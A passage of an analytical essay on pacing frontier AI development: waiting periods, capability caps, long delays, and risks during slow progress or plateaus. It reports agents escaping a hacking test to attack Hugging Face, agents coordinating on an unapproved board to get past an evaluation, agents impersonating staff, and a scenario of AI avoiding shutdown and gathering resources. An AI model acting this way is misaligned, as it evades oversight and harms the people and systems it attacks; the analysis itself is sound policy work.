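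Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The formula partly supports the comparison, because the same wait causes a longer delay when each model speeds up research more. If s were 3, a 60-day wait would delay each generation by 40 days, but the delay could never exceed 60 days, however large s became.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar estimates from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a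 model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. They don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's estimates, because both calculations come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Lifland's group estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research continues, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its plans, so investors apparently didn't expect the commitments to cost much.

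A 60-day wait would let evaluators finish some tests on a new model before it helped to build its successor, a benefit that the count of days leaves out. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a new model, so a 14-day wait would barely be enough. An investigation like METR's at Anthropic, which took 11 weeks, would not be finished even in 60 days.

### OpenAI's capability limits and Kaplan's reply

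OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

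If developers kept to such limits, they would create a series of temporary plateaus, each lasting until the safeguards caught up. A waiting period, by contrast, ends after a set number of days even if the safety work hasn't succeeded. But the limits would require everyone to agree on how to measure capability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm, also called the loss, is

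log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens in the sample. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power. A cap on computing power would not limit gains from using it more efficiently, which seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

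Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but described serious drawbacks to using loss. The loss describes a model after its initial training on text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it, and a limit on it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

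In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the most advanced models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

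At that rate, the public index would gain about 7 points a year instead of 14. By the usual rule of thumb, the time horizon would double roughly every eight months, only slightly slower than METR's original trend. A perplexity cap would therefore roughly double the remaining warning time, but growth would still be far from the linear path in the table. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to other models, especially if developers put all their effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict.

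### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, proposes a much longer delay. In its scenario, "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and humanity delays it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. It also lets governments see what everyone is doing and enforce the agreed limits. The two countries deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI hardware.

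The six authors, from the AI Futures Project and elsewhere, recommend this but don't expect it to happen. They wrote it as a detailed story to test whether the policies could work, and even in the story, governments put them in place imperfectly and "only in the nick of time". A delay of about ten years would be enough to pass a law as slow as the AI Act, with almost five years to spare. It would be too short for talks as slow as the UN's, so a direct agreement between the two main AI powers is more promising than a global treaty.

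The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody slows development, so the scenario's 2029 agreement could come two years too late. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead, while the United States tried to slow China down.

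### Months or many years?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

Unlike the AI Act, aligning a superintelligence has no response time on record, because no one has ever done it. Amodei and Lifland also set different standards, so a year of good research might greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei hopes, and still leave it far higher than Lifland would accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that existing safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

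Much depends on whether AI can do the safety research itself. If it speeds up that work as much as it speeds up work on capabilities, a few months could bring progress that used to take years. Lifland calls the companies' plans to use AI this way nebulous. The plans also require people to trust research done by systems that may not be trustworthy, so they seem a weak reason to settle for a short delay.

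Häggström thinks slowing down is the wrong goal, and compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop the car. He had described Amodei's September proposal as braking from 90 km/h to 50, but after reading about the 14 days, he decided 85 would have been more accurate. Based on the modelling above, even the 60-to-90-day wait would fall well short of the year or two that Amodei considers useful.

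### China, enforcement and lost benefits

The most common objection to a long delay is that China would keep developing AI. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He supports a modest slowdown, along with limits on chip exports and attempts to cooperate with China on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

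Lifland answers that the lead is far too short for a slowdown of many years. The objection is therefore weak against a delay of a few months, which can fit within a lead, but a ten-year delay would need China's agreement. Cooperation has barely begun. Amodei mentions American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but involves far less cooperation than inspecting each other's data centres.

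Even agreement among American companies is hard. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry has discussed. It predicts a "reality check" for OpenAI on how difficult it is to pace AI, let alone get every developer to agree. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

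Somebody also has to check that developers follow the rules. Amodei takes banking as an example, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would need to know when a new model was ready and when staff first used it for research, and outsiders can't see those dates. Brinsa says the date each model became available to most employees was one of the most useful facts Anthropic gave METR. Developers could also release many small improvements and argue that none was "significantly" stronger than the last. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous training runs, but expects disputed decisions because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

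An international agreement would be harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to find secret projects as well as check declared ones. Plan A relies on openness to do this, but published research would also help any country that decided to break the agreement. A long pause also risks a sudden jump in capability when it ends, if chips and ideas pile up in the meantime.

Some of these difficulties don't count against preparing to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's research arm argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause frontier development. Countries can build inspection systems and agree on terms before deciding whether to use them, so they could respond faster if they later had to use them.

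Delay would also lead to deaths that advanced AI could have prevented. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would lead to up to 200 million deaths, and a 126-day delay to about 7 million. The toll would be lower if existing AI kept improving medicine in the meantime.

If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the ten-year delay would have to cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 2.5 percentage points to break even. The 126-day delay would need a cut of less than a tenth of a point. Larsen and colleagues think the current race has a "scarily high" chance of ending in extinction or global dictatorship, so 2.5 points is small compared with the risk they see. Someone who puts the whole risk of extinction at 1% would reject the ten-year delay on this calculation,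 but could still accept one of a few months.

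## What can go wrong when progress is slow or has stopped?

Slowing or stopping AI progress helps only with dangers that haven't arrived yet. AI agents can already break into computer systems, and a plateau wouldn't remove that ability or keep it from spreading. The extra time can also cause harm if people hand more decisions to AI or stop preparing for stronger models.

### What existing models can already do

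In July 2026, some OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. At first, people thought one or two agents were responsible, but METR found that about 700 had attacked over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. The public learned this only in late August, when OpenAI and two independent research groups published their reports (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

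If AI progress had stopped for good the day before the attack, the same agents could still have carried it out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three smaller incidents that followed in October 2026, in which agents taking part in another company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff but got no private data.

People can also misuse existing models deliberately. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that a model anyone can download could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

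If AI capability stops improving, defenders have a chance to catch up. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that today's best model can find, and its developers fix a fifth of the remaining ones every month. After a year, about 70 are left. If models keep improving, each new one finds flaws that the last one missed, so the developers have more to fix.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes how hard responding to security flaws is at today's pace. So many critical flaws became public in October 2026 that people called the month "Black October". Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, and expects the exponential rise in known flaws to level off, but only after a long time.

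The Hugging Face attack also taught researchers a lot without causing a disaster. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. On a slower path, people would probably get more such warnings before agents became much more dangerous.

This reply is fairly convincing for software, where a fix can reach millions of computers within days. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. If AI levelled off just above the point where it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, the world could remain exposed for many years.

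### Cheaper models and models anyone can download

Even if the most capable AI models stop improving, their capabilities can keep spreading as they become cheaper to use. In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that required $1 million worth of AI use would cost about $77,000 a year later and $5,900 after two years.

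In one case, the cost fell even faster. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop. But Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the decline slows as a capability gets older, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. On a plateau, no new capabilities would arrive, so the slower rate would gradually become typical, though it still amounts to a hundredfold drop every three years.

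Open-weight models follow the frontier closely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the current best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, this lag was 93 days, or 177 days for the best American open-weight model. The true lag could be longer, because developers may have had equally good private models earlier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early 2026.

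Open-weight models lag a little further behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer model. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

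Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of capability after a warning time of W, and its developer controls access well. Society then has W, plus the time by which open models lag behind closed ones, to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model. With a lag of four to seven months, good access control adds little time if the response takes three years.

The lag between frontier and open-weight models also gives defenders a head start, because a developer can let them use its best model before attackers have anything as good. On a plateau, defenders would lose this advantage, because open-weight models would probably catch up within months and attackers could use them.

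There are several good replies. Estimates of the price decline vary, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at five- to tenfold a year. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article points out that some of the decline may come from investors covering AI companies' losses. Another notes that a benchmark score is much cheaper than finished work, which also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result. That matters less for attackers than for businesses, because attackers can often tolerate failure. A slower decline also only postpones the problem. At fivefold a year, the price of the $1 million attack would take just over three years to fall to $5,900, instead of two.

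Cheap models help defenders too. Hugging Face used an open-weight model in its own defense, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the article reports that critics expect attackers to adapt faster than defenders, and that no developer can enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it. Whether the spread of these models does more harm than good therefore depends on how quickly defenders can act, and a hospital with old equipment and few technical staff may be very slow.

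### Losing influence without an alarm

The warning times in earlier sections assume that a danger arrives at some recognisable level of capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that might have no such level. It argues that small improvements in AI could lead people to permanently lose control over their societies, without any AI system seizing power.

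The argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People influence these systems directly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

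If AI does most of the work, people gradually lose the influence they have because their work is needed, and find it harder to use more direct influence, such as voting. Strikes achieve little when employers can replace the strikers with software. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to voters. This can happen without anyone intending it. Companies that insist on careful human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take.

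Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say over the economy. This could look like a boom while it was happening. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many people can't afford what they need to live.

It would be hard to choose a warning sign for gradual disempowerment. If workers' share of income fell from 60% by half a percentage point a year, it would take 60 years to reach 30%, and no single year's fall would stand out from normal variation. METR's tests wouldn't help, because they measure what AI can do, not how much people have handed over to it. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate the degree of disempowerment, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

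The obvious objection is that people would notice and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out strikes, protest movements, new parties and other conflict that could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

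Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this and reply that pressure in one area weakens resistance in another. Voters might want laws that protect jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Jedlička is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but that doesn't show the resistance would succeed. Conflict itself can also do great damage. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from how people react to the expectation of very advanced AI, which could happen even if that AI never arrives.

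Disempowerment is a much greater danger if AI keeps improving slowly than if it plateaus at a low level. The argument for this danger assumes machines that can compete with people in almost every role. If AI levelled off while still poor at, say, negotiation and long-term planning, employers and governments would still need people for that work, and those people would keep some bargaining power. The danger remains if linear growth eventually leads to broadly superhuman AI, and the slower pace could make each step easier to accept.

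### Complacency and cuts to safety research

Time is useful only if people keep working on the problem. In both slow-progress scenarios in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, investment cuts constrain safety research. The document also warns that slower progress could make later breakthroughs more likely to surprise institutions.

Suppose a plateau gives safety researchers ten years instead of four, but their funding falls by two-thirds. They would do about 3.3 years' worth of work at the old level of funding, less than the four years' worth they would have done without the plateau.

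People may also relax because they wrongly believe progress has slowed. Some thought it had after GPT-5's release, but within six months the longest time horizon METR had measured more than tripled. Jedlička stresses that people act on how they interpret a situation, whether or not they are right, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. A false belief that AI had stalled could therefore lead to cuts in testing and research.

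But a lull could also make each year of research more productive. Researchers could study the same models for years, and evaluators could finish tests before they became too easy. If companies felt less pressure to race, they might agree to rules they would otherwise reject. Governments could also replace lost private funding fairly cheaply, since safety research costs far less than training frontier models. Officials use the British scenarios to test policies, so the scenarios leave out any action by the British government and don't show that the cuts are unavoidable. Complacency is probably the easiest of these dangers to prevent. Governments could, for example, commit several years of funding, but they would have to do so before the lull began.

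### When a plateau ends suddenly

Suppose progress stalls for five years because current methods have reached their limits, but companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. Then researchers find a new method that can turn more computing power into more capability. The first models to use it can draw on all the chips bought during the stall, so capability jumps. People call this stored-up potential a hardware overhang.

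Neural networks are a partial precedent. When they began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, researchers trained them on graphics chips already developed for video games, so nobody had to wait for new hardware.

The main counterargument is that chip production would slow too, because investors would have less reason to pay for chips if AI had stopped improving. Existing chips would also age. The table gives estimates of how much this matters, based on the assumptions that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year before the stall, as it did in the latest year, that chips get 1.3 times better per dollar every year, and that each chip stays useful for four years. The estimates also rely on the new method following the logarithmic rule and gaining as much from each tenfold increase in computing power as recent methods have.

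| Yearly spending during a five-year stall | Computing capacity at the end | Size of the jump, in months of recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rises fast enough to keep capacity growing 2.6-fold a year | 119 times | 24 |
| Stays flat | 6.4 times | 9 |
| Falls by half | 3.2 times | 6 |
| Falls by three-quarters | 1.6 times | 2 |

The scenario in the first row is very unlikely, because spending on a technology that had stopped improving would have to double every year until it reached nearly a third of today's world output. A short stall is more worrying than it appears from that row, because companies would already have ordered chips and begun building data centres. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year through a two-year stall, the jump would equal nine or ten months of progress.

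Chip production might also hold up better than the counterargument implies, because useful AI can keep chips in demand even if it isn't getting smarter. In the British scenario "Slow Burn", AI companies respond to the slowdown by concentrating on industrial construction and selling existing models.

The number of agents that companies can run also matters. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, faster than total computing capacity. When a new method arrived, its developer could run far more agents at once than before the stall. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, so a sudden increase in numbers could be dangerous in itself.

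The hardware overhang therefore seems likely to be worth months of progress rather than many years. A government that had kept preparing could manage that, but it would be a serious problem for a response with little time to spare. The gain from the new method itself is harder to predict. It could be much larger than the gain from the extra chips, and counting chips wouldn't show its size in advance.

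### "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier"

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by Britain's Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes two scenarios with the same low level of progress but very different amounts of harm. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six questions. Even a capability score of 1 means AI is substantially better in 2030 than in 2026. A high security score means less harm.

| Question | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
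|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI? | 1 | 1 |
| How widely available are the best models? | 3 | 5 |
| How secure is AI? | 4 | 2 |
| How deeply do people and firms rely on AI? | 1 | 3 |
| How much work does AI take from people? | 1 | 3 |
| How well do countries cooperate? | 3 | 2 |

Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, the causes are limited computing power, the limits of current designs and a shortage of specialised data. In Open Frontier, international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In both futures, AI outperforms experts at software and cybersecurity, but people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work.

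In Slow Burn, agents sometimes delete files or fall under an attacker's control, and fake videos and images damage elections. But defenders generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, attackers are usually ahead, and AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, avoid shutdown and coordinate many copies. All this happens at the lowest score on the capability scale.

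Two differences explain most of the gap. In Open Frontier, the best downloadable models are nearly as good as the closed ones. More people can examine them for faults, but users can easily remove their safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do. Firms also give AI much more access and freedom to act than in Slow Burn, where legal and social limits restrict most systems, so a faulty or hijacked system can do more damage.

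The comparison is an illustration, because the scenarios were written to fit scores chosen in advance. They differ on five questions at once, so they can't show how much each question matters. The gap between open and closed models narrows in Slow Burn too, which suggests that availability alone doesn't decide the outcome. Much depends on the assumption that defence keeps up. In 2026, open models lag closed ones by a few months, which looks closer to Open Frontier on availability.

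### Which risks does extra time reduce?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Moving to broadly superhuman AI is a step risk, and extra time can reduce it if researchers use that time to learn how to control such systems. Living with cheap, widely available AI that can help people build weapons is a state risk, so the total risk grows with each year that the situation lasts.

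Suppose that condition brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is then about 5% over five years and about 18% over twenty. Staying on the plateau for the extra 15 years would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of the later transition by more than it added, or brought enough other benefits. If defenders halved the yearly risk every five years, the twenty-year total would be about 9%.

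Extra time therefore helps most against dangers that people can study and fix before they arrive, and against those, like software flaws and job losses, that society can adapt to faster than they grow. It does little to stop one person from misusing a model already on their computer. It worsens dangers that grow with use, because each year brings more users, cheaper attacks and more decisions that people are no longer used to making.
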